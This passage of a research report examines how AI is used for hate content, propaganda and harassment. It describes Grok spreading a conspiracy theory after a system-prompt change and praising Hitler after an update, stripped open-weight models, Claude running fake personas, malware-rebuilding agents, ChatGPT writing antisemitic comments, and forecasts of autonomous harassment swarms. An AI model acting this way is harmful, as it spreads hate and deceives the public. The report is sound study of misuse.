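Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit, tests how models respond to requests extremists might make. Its press release *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) announced the benchmark behind *Guardrails Under Test*. Each request in the benchmark was a single question in English, with no jailbreak and no second attempt after a refusal. The requests covered only 26 of about 150 kinds of misuse the organisation had listed. Many of the requests were about attacks, and the press release gives no separate figure for propaganda.

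The results are therefore indirect evidence about hate content. When the testers changed only the stated purpose of a request, the share of requests that models complied with rose from 17% to 42%. Models that rely this heavily on a user's stated purpose will probably have similar trouble with hateful text, which people also request for research, fiction and moderation work.

*Guardrails Under Test* also considers the sceptical argument that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, and that they have historically preferred cheap, simple and accessible technology. It largely accepts this, but argues that an altered open-weight model on a private computer meets those criteria very well.

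The sceptics' point about efficiency is less reassuring for hate content than for attacks, because speed is the main thing a model adds. But this objection to the sceptics is also weaker than it looks. The users Molas and Lopes observed kept returning to free websites such as Bing, despite refusals and bans, and mostly just talked about using private models. That evidence may be out of date, because ready-made altered models have become much easier to get since 2024.

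In October 2026, Tech Against Terrorism released further results, in which three in five models failed the tests, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. Anadolu Ajansı's summary of that report, *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi* (2026), applies the figure to models with their safeguards removed, which makes it much less surprising. The altered models gave detailed answers to requests about radicalisation, attacks and terrorist financing. One of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion parameters, scored 97 out of 100 before the alteration and about 3 afterwards. Eight billion parameters was also the most common size among the altered models that Sokhansanj found on Hugging Face.

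### Counts of AI-made posts

Several monitoring groups have counted AI-made posts. CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026) covers 307 posts from January 2025 to February 2026 on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. CyberWell is a non-profit that monitors antisemitism in English and Arabic. It searches for posts by keyword, and trained analysts then review each one. It uses the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition of antisemitism and adds two categories of its own, for denying attacks on Jews and for claiming that Jews staged them.

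The 307 posts received more than 30 million views and 2.8 million interactions, the most views of any dataset CyberWell has compiled. The average is about 98,000 views a post, although a few very popular videos may account for much of the total. Instagram had a quarter of the posts but 65% of the engagement. One hateful video that a platform recommends may therefore reach more people than thousands of posts that few people see.

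Nearly all of the posts (98.4%) date from June 2025 or later, and CyberWell describes that month as a sharp turning point. AI-made songs celebrating violence spread that month, during the war between Israel and Iran. The increase is probably real, but its size is uncertain because CyberWell's analysts selected the posts rather than sampling them at random.

Platforms had removed 63.5% of the posts, with rates ranging from 88% on TikTok to 28% on YouTube and 20% on X. CyberWell says the overall rate was higher than usual because the dataset had relatively few posts from X and many violent posts, which platforms treat more strictly than other hate. A third of the posts called for or justified violence against Jews, more than twice the share in CyberWell's 2025 collection of antisemitic posts. CyberWell also reports posts to several of the platforms, so unreported posts may be removed less often.

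CyberWell found that posts glorifying or inciting violence often received hundreds of thousands or millions of views before platforms removed them. The posts that stayed online tended to use jokes, coded language or disclaimers calling the content satire.

A larger count comes from *Generative AI and the German Far Right* (Hiller and Maristany de las Casas, 2025), which covers 883 posts with AI-made images, video or audio from 92 accounts between April 2023 and November 2024. More than 350 came from accounts associated with the Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a far-right party with seats in the German parliament. The rest came from sympathetic media outlets, online communities and individuals. The collection included 102 music videos and posts from three invented female influencers. Many posts attacked refugees, immigrants or LGBTQ+ people, but others mocked political opponents or showed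 an idealised Germany, so only some of the 883 far-right posts are hate content.

The researchers work for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. They aimed to collect about 200 posts from each platform and found only 85 on YouTube, so the total of 883 mainly reflects their target. AfD accounts published more than 50 posts with AI-made content in October 2024, or nearly two a day across all platforms, which is a better indication of volume. The researchers say AI lets the party and its supporters publish more than they otherwise could. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't compare the party's output with and without AI, and they describe the technology as a complement to existing strategies.

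In the month after the institute reported the posts, the platforms did not add an AI label to any of them. Only 4% of the posts had one.

Maximilian Krah, an AfD politician, used AI-generated pictures of fictional German families and nationalist demonstrations as thumbnails for 28 videos, which received more than 1.3 million views, according to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI-Generated Aesthetics and the Politics of the German Far-Right* (2025). That is about 46,000 views per video. Krah was already well known, and these figures don't show how many people would have watched the videos with ordinary thumbnails.

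Politicians can also spread other people's AI content. EDMO's *How the European far right is using AI-generated content to engage voters* describes a TikTok trend in which users made videos of European capitals at another time. The trend later turned racist, and the Italian politician Silvia Sardone reposted one of these videos. TRT World's *European far-right figures exploit AI videos to fuel racist, anti-Islam sentiment online* reports that far-right leaders have used such clips to promote racist views while falsely suggesting that AI is objective. In these cases, volunteers and curious users make the videos for free, and politicians share them with their existing followers.

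Older estimates suggest that AI-made items were a small part of extremist and hateful content at first. In February 2024, GNET (2024) described Telegram channels devoted to AI-made far-right memes and propaganda that held thousands of images and had several thousand subscribers. According to Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content* (2023), Tech Against Terrorism estimated that year that people were creating about 5,000 AI-made items of terrorist content a week, or roughly 700 a day. Tonneau and colleagues' figures imply about 225,000 hateful posts a day in 2022 on Twitter alone, in eight languages. Terrorist content and hate speech are different categories, but the gap is so wide that AI would have added very little to the total in 2023.

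None of these counts would reliably reveal a flood of machine-written text. Hiller and Maristany de las Casas looked for signs such as deformed hands, garbled lettering and speech that didn't match a person's lips, and used software that checks images, video and audio. These checks don't apply to written comments. Even for images, they think they missed some AI content because AI tools kept improving. Monitoring groups mostly report pictures and videos, but that is weak evidence against bulk text campaigns. Extremists may well prefer pictures and videos because they attract more attention, but researchers can also recognise them as AI-generated far more easily than text.

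### Grok

A chatbot can also spread hateful claims because of a change by its developer. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, repeatedly brought up a debunked conspiracy theory about a "white genocide" in South Africa in public replies to X posts about baseball, Medicaid and the new pope. *Grok's 'White Genocide' Responses Show How Generative AI Can Be Weaponized*, a Talking Points Memo article by computer scientists who study AI misuse, uses the incident to explain how this can happen.

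Chatbots typically have a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer adds to every user's question. Developers use it partly as a safeguard, for instance to tell the model which requests to refuse. Somebody with access to Grok's system prompt apparently used it to promote the conspiracy theory. The exact wording is unknown, but independent researchers got similar replies when they put instructions of this kind before their own questions. The day after the incident, xAI blamed an unauthorised change by a rogue employee.

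In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and again blamed its own update, which had been live for about 16 hours and had made Grok likely to echo the views in users' posts, including extremist ones. Users' provocations therefore contributed in July, whereas many of the people who received the conspiracy theory in May had asked about something else.

Users had tried to influence chatbots on X before. Molas and Lopes saw people drawing them into arguments about divisive subjects to generate traffic, and "correcting" accurate answers in the hope of changing later ones. They found no proof that the corrections affected the model. In May 2025, one change to Grok's instructions affected replies across the whole platform at once. Whoever made it didn't need to find a jailbreak or maintain fake accounts, and Grok's replies appeared under posts that people were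 already reading. But because Grok is a hosted model, xAI could also correct the instructions for everyone at once.

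## How organised propaganda and harassment operations have used AI tools

Governments and their contractors have staff, budgets and thousands of fake accounts, so they can get bulk text to readers more easily than volunteers on 4chan can. The best evidence about their use of AI comes from case studies that developers of hosted models publish about accounts they have banned. Nearly all the content in these cases was political rather than hateful, although some of it was meant to intimidate particular people.

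### China's "cyber special operations"

The most detailed case, from OpenAI's February 2026 report, involves a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 the user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and who became prime minister later that month. ChatGPT refused. The plan called for spreading negative comments about her through fake accounts and sending Japanese politicians emails, in the name of foreign residents, that criticised her views on immigration. It also called for accusing her of far-right leanings and stirring up anger about living costs and US tariffs.

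At the end of October the user came back for help polishing a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, already under way. OpenAI found the campaign's hashtag on X, Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv, along with memes that its models did not appear to have made. The refusal therefore delayed the campaign by about two weeks at most.

Another of the user's reports mentioned experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese open-weight models that the teams ran on their own computers. OpenAI could not confirm this and does not know which tool, if any, generated the posts about Takaichi. Still, Musser's cost analysis would predict a move to an open-weight model once a hosted one becomes unreliable.

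The campaign reached almost nobody. Its YouTube videos had single-digit views, its tweets typically had no engagement, and its most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views. These figures may be too low, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, and OpenAI could count only what remained online.

The same user's reports described a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese government. They claimed that 300 people worked on it in one province, with similar teams in others, and that it used thousands of accounts on more than 300 foreign platforms. Many of its 100 or more tactics required little writing. Operators said they had posted abusive replies to Hui Bo, a dissident on X, provoked him into arguing back, and filed thousands of complaints about his answers. They also claimed to have set up dozens of lookalike accounts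 so that people searching for him would find a fake. OpenAI could not verify the complaints, but by late November 2025 X had restricted his account, and a search for his name turned up the imitations.

Operators also said they had used more than 50 fake accounts against a single pro-Taiwan user, posting hostile comments, sending terrorist images by private message and filing false reports. They spread a fake obituary of a living dissident and linked three other dissidents to a sex scandal in posts that were often homophobic. The sex-scandal posts, which seem to have begun in mid-2023, are the programme's clearest example of hate speech, but OpenAI does not say that AI wrote them.

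The user mainly asked ChatGPT to help edit status reports. According to those reports, the teams used other AI models for monitoring, profiling targets, translation and writing, and supported some of their false complaints with AI-made screenshots.

One unit reported more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments. That is very little engagement for propaganda, but harassment doesn't need a large audience, because only the target has to see it. The user claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up. These claims may be exaggerated, since people who write progress reports for their superiors have a reason to overstate their success, and three of the targeted accounts that OpenAI checked were still active at the end of November 2025.

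### Other operations and their reach

OpenAI published three more reports on influence operations later in 2026. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two groups of accounts, probably based in China, that posted about data centres, tariffs and technology. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described a campaign built around a supposed think tank called the International Burke Institute. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) described a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one that placed articles under invented names.

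OpenAI rates such operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution. A 1 means the content stayed on one platform and did not spread, a 3 means it appeared on several platforms and reached some real users, and a 4 means it got into mainstream media. The scale measures how far content travelled, not how many people saw or believed it.

| Operation and date of report | What OpenAI's models did | Content | Reach |
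|---|---|---|---|
| Support for a Russian "cult leader" arrested in Argentina (February) | Wrote and translated articles; wrote comments | Praise for him; attacks on the courts and a magazine | Low 4 |
| Rybar, a Russian media network (February) | Wrote and translated posts; made promotional videos | Pro-Russian politics | High 3 |
| Posts on US data centres (June) | Wrote comments; made images; wrote code to automate logins; edited work reports | US politics; some harassment of Chinese dissidents | 1 |
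| Posts on US technology and tariffs (June) | Wrote comments; drew cartoons; edited work reports | US politics; some antisemitism and harassment | 1 |
| Burke Institute (August) | Wrote posts and replies; made logos | Pro-Russian politics | Low 3 |
| Russian operation in Latin America (October) | Wrote internal reports, fake leaked documents and scripts for audio | Politics, mainly against Ukraine | 5 |
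| Iranian articles (October) | Improved articles; wrote pitches to editors, comments and internal reports | Politics, mainly the US-Iran war | 4 |

The operation with the highest rating relied little on AI-written posts. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT for reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. They appear to have controlled a research centre whose Latin American employees produced most of its content themselves, without knowing they were working for Russians.

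Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, describes two of the forgeries that got the most attention. One was a fake recording of a Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians. In the other, a water company employee warned that the Bolivian government was about to cut off La Paz's water, which the government denied. OpenAI counted fact-checks and official denials as signs of reach, and it gave the operation a 5, a rating it had never given before.

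The Iranian operation's seven invented journalists placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The same operators used ChatGPT to write batches of comments in English and Persian, but these attracted few likes, views or replies (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Even the articles often drew little reaction from readers, according to Johnson.

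In an even closer comparison, a Rybar operator generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827. The tweets were not identical, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a 2,600-fold difference in views.

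OpenAI's investigators reached a similar conclusion two years earlier. Ben Nimmo, who led the company's first published study of these operations, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped them produce more content and better translations but did not solve their main problem, which was distribution. None of the operations in that study used only AI-generated content.

The Burke Institute filled its website with even less effort, by copying. OpenAI checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name. The institute claimed a long list of distinguished experts. At least three of them, who had worked for the Council on Foreign Relations, had never heard of the institute, according to the Council's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. Fortune (2026) contacted another supposed contributor, who hadn't known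 that the site was using her name. The institute maintains that it is a legitimate think tank. Most of its social media posts got few views, although the Telegram channels connected to the operation generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

OpenAI rarely says how much text its models produced for an operation. For the Argentine campaign, it found instructions that each fake account should post 20 times a day, which a person could easily do. Rybar's operator drafted a proposal for political interference in Africa that included local agents and large public events, with a budget of up to $600,000 a year. At current prices, machine-written text would have cost a negligible part of that budget.

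The group that posted about technology and tariffs came closest to mass-producing hate. Its operators asked ChatGPT for large batches of short, colloquial comments in Chinese, often specifying how many they wanted. Some of the comments repeated antisemitic tropes, and others attacked dissidents. One operator described the accounts as a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. OpenAI gives no count of the antisemitic comments and does not say whether anyone read them. It placed the whole operation in the lowest category, and most posts got little or no engagement.

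### Cases from Anthropic

Anthropic's reports suggest that operators use Claude in similar ways. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to the Florida radio station WDBO, it includes nine influence cases in which groups created hundreds of accounts posing as ordinary people, then promoted one political view for a week. The cases came from Russia, Iran, Turkey, the Gulf, South Asia, Africa and Europe.

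State media organisations also used Claude. DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that Iranian propagandists used it to draft the doctrine for their campaigns and to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. A former chief editor of the Moldovan branch of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, used it to produce large numbers of articles.

An earlier operation, which Anthropic exposed in 2025, relied more on AI to manage accounts. A commercial group used Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas on Facebook and X, according to Software Plaza's *Claude AI Exploited in Global Influence Campaign Using 100+ Fake Political Personas*. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users for several paying clients. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote content and decided when the accounts would comment on, like or share real users' posts. The personas deliberately expressed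 moderate views, so this content was far from hate speech.

### Why jailbreaks hardly feature

OpenAI's reports from February, June and August 2026 do not describe a jailbreak in any of the influence operations. The operators got around the company's ban on users in Russia and China by hiding their location. They also asked for text that hid its origin, for example by avoiding phrases typical of a Russian speaker. But a comment criticising tariffs is an ordinary thing to request. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context.

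Hateful or threatening requests are easier to recognise, and in two cases ChatGPT refused them. It would not plan the campaign against Takaichi or write inflammatory personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, for the data-centre group. But it did produce antisemitic comments in the other June case, apparently without a jailbreak. It may have treated them as political opinion, which would fit with how poorly many detectors perform on hate without slurs.

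Jailbreaks may be more common than these reports indicate. Anthropic says that sophisticated users continually test its safeguards and try to get around them, and a developer has good reasons not to publicise a method that worked. Still, the reports show that someone running political propaganda usually doesn't need a jailbreak. An operator producing openly hateful text would more often need to jailbreak a well-defended hosted model or use a different one, and the Chinese police user's reports suggest that a well-funded organisation prefers to switch models.

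### One propaganda site before and after AI

A developer normally sees only what happens after an operator opens an account, so developers' case studies can't show how much AI increased an operation's output. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, measured this for DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence network. They downloaded nearly everything the site had published and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, an average of about 94 a day.

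Until 20 September 2023, DC Weekly copied articles almost word for word from a few other sites, mainly the right-wing Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. From that day its wording no longer matched anything online, although the facts, quotations and pictures still came from identifiable stories elsewhere. One article included a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. The researchers could therefore date the switch to AI precisely and compare the site's output before and after.

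The site's daily output was 2.4 times as high after it adopted AI as before. Wack and colleagues took the earlier figure from the site's busier months, because output had slowed in the two months before the switch and using those months would have exaggerated the effect. Quality did not obviously suffer, as 880 American adults who read articles from one period or the other found the site about equally credible.

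AI may not account for the whole increase. The study had no comparison site that kept the old method, and Wack and colleagues acknowledge that something else might have changed at DC Weekly at the same time. The war between Israel and Hamas also began 17 days after the switch and gave news sites more to publish. The 2.4 figure compares AI with copying, which already took very little work, so it doesn't show how much faster AI is than a human writer.

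AI let the operators change the slant of the articles they copied. Leaked notes show that they told the model to be cynical about the US government and to favour Republicans, which let them use mainstream sources such as Fox News as well as sites that already shared their outlook. The model also translated Russian state media and scored incoming stories for importance. These editorial instructions would not require a jailbreak, and the content was political.

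The range of subjects changed too. The researchers used a language model to score from 0 to 1 how confidently each article could be said to mention a subject. Between June and October the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime, and a substantial increase remained after they allowed for coverage of Ukraine and Israel. They also report that topic diversity rose from 0.29 to 0.45, but this separate measure averages how many topics each article mixes, which isn't quite the same as how many the site covered.

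Most of DC Weekly's 22,889 articles were probably there to make the site look real. Its purpose was to launder more than a dozen invented stories. One claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. A hate campaign could likewise surround a few hateful posts with harmless bulk text, and a hate-speech detector would rightly pass nearly all of the campaign's output.

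Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 items a week at its height in 2016 with a staff of 400, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. That is two or three items per person per week, far fewer than Musser assumed one worker could write in an hour, so the count probably leaves out much of what the staff wrote. DC Weekly averaged more than 650 articles a week on one website, but it was rewriting other people's news. The two figures are too different to use for comparing the operations' productivity.

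### AI swarms

In most of these cases, people seem to have decided what to post, when and where, although in Anthropic's 2025 case Claude chose when the accounts would react to other users. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) predict operations in which AI agents make most of those decisions. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they say, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms.

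A conventional bot network repeats a message on a schedule, and platforms often catch it because its accounts behave alike. AI agents in a swarm would each have their own slang, profile picture and posting rhythm. They could map the social connections in a community, join it, test many versions of a message and share the most successful one with each other. Because they never stop, they could spend months gaining the members' trust before trying to influence them.

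Among other harms, the paper forecasts harassment by thousands of personas posing as unconnected members of the public. They could send a journalist or a dissident tailored abuse and adjust it as the target responded. The target might withdraw from public life before investigators worked out that the anger was artificial. In Hui Bo's case, staff were already doing parts of this by hand. They posted abuse, waited for his reaction and exploited it.

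It is harder to judge whether a swarm would reach more people. The paper points to the Internet Research Agency's Twitter campaign in 2016, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and argues that AI could overcome the cost and slowness of human operators. But slowness may not have been the main obstacle. How well Rybar's six tweets did depended on who posted them, and a thousand new agents would start with no followers. The forecast depends on agents earning an audience over time, which is plausible for a persona that converses well for a year but remains largely untested outside experiments. Abuse sent directly to a target doesn't need an audience, so swarms might help harassment sooner than they help propaganda.

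Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a paper on the risks for Africa published in October, separate the forecast from the evidence. They write that fully autonomous swarms are "not yet proven to be widely deployed", and they divide AI-supported influence operations into four levels:

| Level | What happens | Evidence from real operations |
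|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted content | People use a model to write, translate or vary messages | Common in OpenAI's reports; DC Weekly |
| Coordinated personas | Many accounts keep distinct identities, but people direct them | Anthropic's 2025 case with over 100 personas |
| Adaptive campaign | Agents respond to engagement and change messages or targets with less supervision | No clear case, though Claude's choice of when to react in Anthropic's 2025 case is a step towards it |
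| Goal-revising swarm | Agents also change their own intermediate goals and divide up the work | None; the paper calls this level speculative |

The levels come from the paper, and the right-hand column applies them to the cases in this section. By this standard, neither a huge quantity of machine-written text nor a set of fake accounts posting it on a fixed schedule is a swarm. Someone could still flood a target with hate using nothing above the second level.

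The paper predicts that mixed operations will come first, with people contributing local knowledge, established accounts and judgement while AI produces text in volume and translates it. This seems particularly likely where models are weak in the local language. Models perform poorly in many African languages, which makes fully automated propaganda in those languages less convincing. But it also makes automated moderation less effective, and an operator can hire a local speaker to correct the text.

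Adaptive agents are already used in other kinds of abuse. Anthropic describes Russian hackers whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected their malicious software and rebuilt it until it went undetected. OpenAI's February report describes a Cambodian scam in which a chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist before passing victims to other staff. Neither case involved propaganda, but both suggest that using such agents for propaganda depends more on someone deciding to do it than on better technology. Evidence from cybercrime forums also shows criminals automating earlier than extremists, so the absence of a confirmed swarm in late 2026 is only mildly reassuring.

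### What developers see and choose to publish

A developer sees requests to its own models and very little else. One of the operators in OpenAI's February report used Google's Gemini for images. OpenAI learned this only because the operator asked ChatGPT to write prompts for Gemini and to alter a picture Gemini had apparently made. Nobody has comparable records for an open-weight model run on a private computer. If safeguards push the most hateful work onto such models, developers will report less hate content even if the total amount stays the same.

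AI developers have an advantage over social media companies because they may notice an operation while its operators are still preparing it. But closing the operators' accounts doesn't necessarily end the operation. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that returned after OpenAI had exposed it a year earlier, and that also used other companies' AI tools to make videos. The BBC and researchers at Clemson University, not OpenAI, publicly exposed DC Weekly.

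Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found, so they probably make operators look more sophisticated than most are. A company's interests may affect the choice too. OpenAI devoted its June report to operations that had hardly any audience but attacked the construction of data centres, on which its business depends, and the security of ChatGPT. The facts may well be right, and OpenAI openly says the campaigns failed to spread, but it might not have reported a campaign of the same size against a small religious minority.

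The categories developers use also affect which kinds of misuse appear in their reports. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and the copying of its models, but has no category for hate speech or private harassment. A person who used Claude to write a thousand abusive messages to a former colleague would fit none of these categories, so the report could omit such cases even if Anthropic had banned many people for them.

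## Whether more hateful text means more harm

Most of the operations that AI developers have exposed found few readers. If bulk text usually has so few readers, making it easier to produce does little damage. But someone who wants to torment one person doesn't need an audience, so volume may matter much more for harassment than for propaganda. Nearly all the research on this question, however, is about false news or ordinary politics.

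### The argument that attention is the limit

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argued that fears about AI and false news were overblown. In their view, extra supply leads people to consume more false news only if it is scarce or if some people want more than they can find. Neither seems to be true. False news is free and abundant, yet the average internet user sees very little of it. A small group of very active users reads most of it because they seek it out. Language models don't give people more time to read or lower the cost of reaching them.

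Much of the sceptics' argument also applies to hate. Tonneau and colleagues' estimate of 225,000 hateful tweets a day dates from before ChatGPT, so anyone who wanted hateful text could already find it. But one of the sceptics' calculations doesn't carry over. Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that people see so much more reliable news than false news that AI would have to raise the appeal of false news by 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to change the overall balance. A threat, however, still harms the person who receives it, even if they also receive twenty friendly messages.

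In *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) returned to the subject after the 2024 elections and concluded that AI had mattered far less than politicians' own willingness to lie. Their best evidence about volume is a field experiment in which 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. They also consider the finding that people are more likely to believe a claim they have heard repeatedly. When researchers repeated false statements by Donald Trump, Republicans believed them more and Democrats believed them less. Repeated hate might likewise strengthen the views of people already inclined toward it and put off the rest.

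Skeptics doubt that AI could flood public debate, since most people get their news from a few sources they trust. This argument is weaker for hate, because people often come across hateful comments underneath something they chose to read, and they can't control who replies to it.

Scarce attention alone doesn't make extra posts harmless. If a platform showed posts at random, doubling the number of hateful ones would nearly double the number people saw, as long as hate remained a small share of the total. The sceptics' argument that extra posts add little harm depends on how unevenly posts reach people. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* points out that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times as persuasive as average ones. A post that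 is twice as persuasive as average but has only 1,000 readers should change far fewer minds than an average post with 100,000. Most extra posts from accounts without followers go unseen, and a popular account that posts more competes with its own earlier posts for the same followers' time.

### What machine-written text could add

The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* briefly states the opposing view that the main risk may come from the scale, speed and coordination of AI content rather than from how persuasive each message is. A model also removes the limits that a person's language, skill and stamina place on what they can produce.

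Some sceptics accept part of this. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will continue to read little political news and that public opinion will remain hard to change. But it also predicts that AI will have some of its greatest effects where it helps people with limited capacity produce content. A lone harasser fits that description much better than a Chinese police programme with 300 staff in one province. Simon, Altay and Mercier also acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with strong news media. Hateful propaganda may have been scarcer in languages that few propagandists could write.

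Volume might also make a fringe opinion look common. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people adjust their views to what their peers seem to think, more than to evidence, so a crowd of apparently independent accounts could shift opinion without good arguments. Older campaigns pasted the same message in many places. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* considers the effect of having a model reword the message each time, so that the repetition is harder to notice.

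Whether machine-written posts could make a view look popular depends on how much else is posted in the same place. On a platform with tens of millions of posts a day, another thousand can't make any view look popular. In a neighbourhood group whose members write 40 comments a day, 60 machine-written ones would be the majority. Kilcher's ten bots produced about a tenth of the posts on /pol/. The best-known attempt on a large platform, the Internet Research Agency's Twitter campaign in 2016, had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues point out that the campaign also aimed to spread distrust, which those measures would miss.

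### How persuasive machine-written text is

Machine-written political text can change the minds of people who read it. An early experiment, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, tested articles by GPT-3. Stafford, in a summary with the same title, reports that reading propaganda doubled the share of people who agreed with its main claim, and that professional human propaganda did only slightly better than GPT-3's.

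*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments, with 76,977 British adults and 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a model that argued for it. Some people only read a 200-word message, which is closer to what a bulk campaign would produce. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points (41%) more than a message did, which implies that the message alone moved them about 7 points.

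Seven points is a lot for one message, but these people had agreed to read it and gave their opinion straight afterwards, unlike somebody scrolling past a hateful post. The machine-written texts in HateBench were also only a third as long on average.

Personalising the arguments made them only slightly more persuasive. Across several methods, some of which used participants' age, gender and politics, personalisation added an average of 0.43 points to the change in opinion, and never more than one point. This is evidence against the idea that tailored propaganda is especially dangerous. It is weak evidence about tailored abuse, such as a message that mentions someone's street or children, because that is meant to frighten the person and the researchers measured changes of opinion.

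A small model can be nearly as persuasive as a large one. In one experiment, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote at least 12 versions of each reply, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade. This selection raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, at least as high as that of one version of GPT-4o. A propagandist who uses an open-weight model to avoid safeguards therefore needn't give up much persuasive power, though the model that picked the replies in this experiment was a version of GPT-4o.

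Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. These included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000, but AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. It also moved opinions 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

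The AI's persuasive advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across groups of people and models, the number of claims correlated closely with persuasiveness. But each participant was paying attention to a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, so the finding may not apply to mass-produced posts that nobody opens.

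In the 2026 results, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and participants were hardly any more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of the claims were false. This makes Simon and Altay's earlier suggestion that models might persuade best when the facts are on their side less reassuring, especially since hateful propaganda often relies on invented statistics. The importance of claims also suggests that bare insults would persuade very few people. Text that looks informative, like the pseudo-academic antisemitism that Münker and Sartori collected, is probably more dangerous.

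The effects mostly faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A propagandist would have to keep reaching the same people, and would face the problem of getting their attention each time.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) distinguish receiving a message from accepting it, and argue that most research covers only acceptance. In their experiments, with about 10,400 people, chatbots were roughly as persuasive as campaign videos. They also simulated a real campaign and estimated that persuading a voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. Machine-written text costs so little that nearly all of the $48 to $74 must be spent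 on getting people to talk to the chatbot. They concluded that traditional campaigning is much easier to scale up, because it is hard to get large numbers of voters to do this.

None of these experiments tested whether a model could make people hate a group. The messages were about ordinary policies, and Chen and colleagues' chatbots argued in favour of undocumented immigrants and transgender people. People might resist an openly hateful argument more strongly, or a model might succeed by presenting hostility to a minority as a policy position. The experiments can't show which is more likely.

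### What hate does to the people who read it

Research on exposure to hate speech addresses this more directly, but it concerns text that people wrote. Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media*, combined the results of 55 studies published up to December 2021, focusing mainly on bystanders. The table shows some of their results as effect sizes, which are differences in standard deviations. An effect of 0.41 means that the average person who saw hate had a more negative attitude than about 66% of those who didn't.

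| Outcome | Effect size | 95% range | Results combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| More negative attitudes to the group attacked | 0.41 | 0.01 to 0.82 | 8 |
| More negative stereotypes | 0.28 | −0.02 to 0.59 | 9 |
| Trust between groups | −0.31 | −0.56 to −0.06 | 2 |
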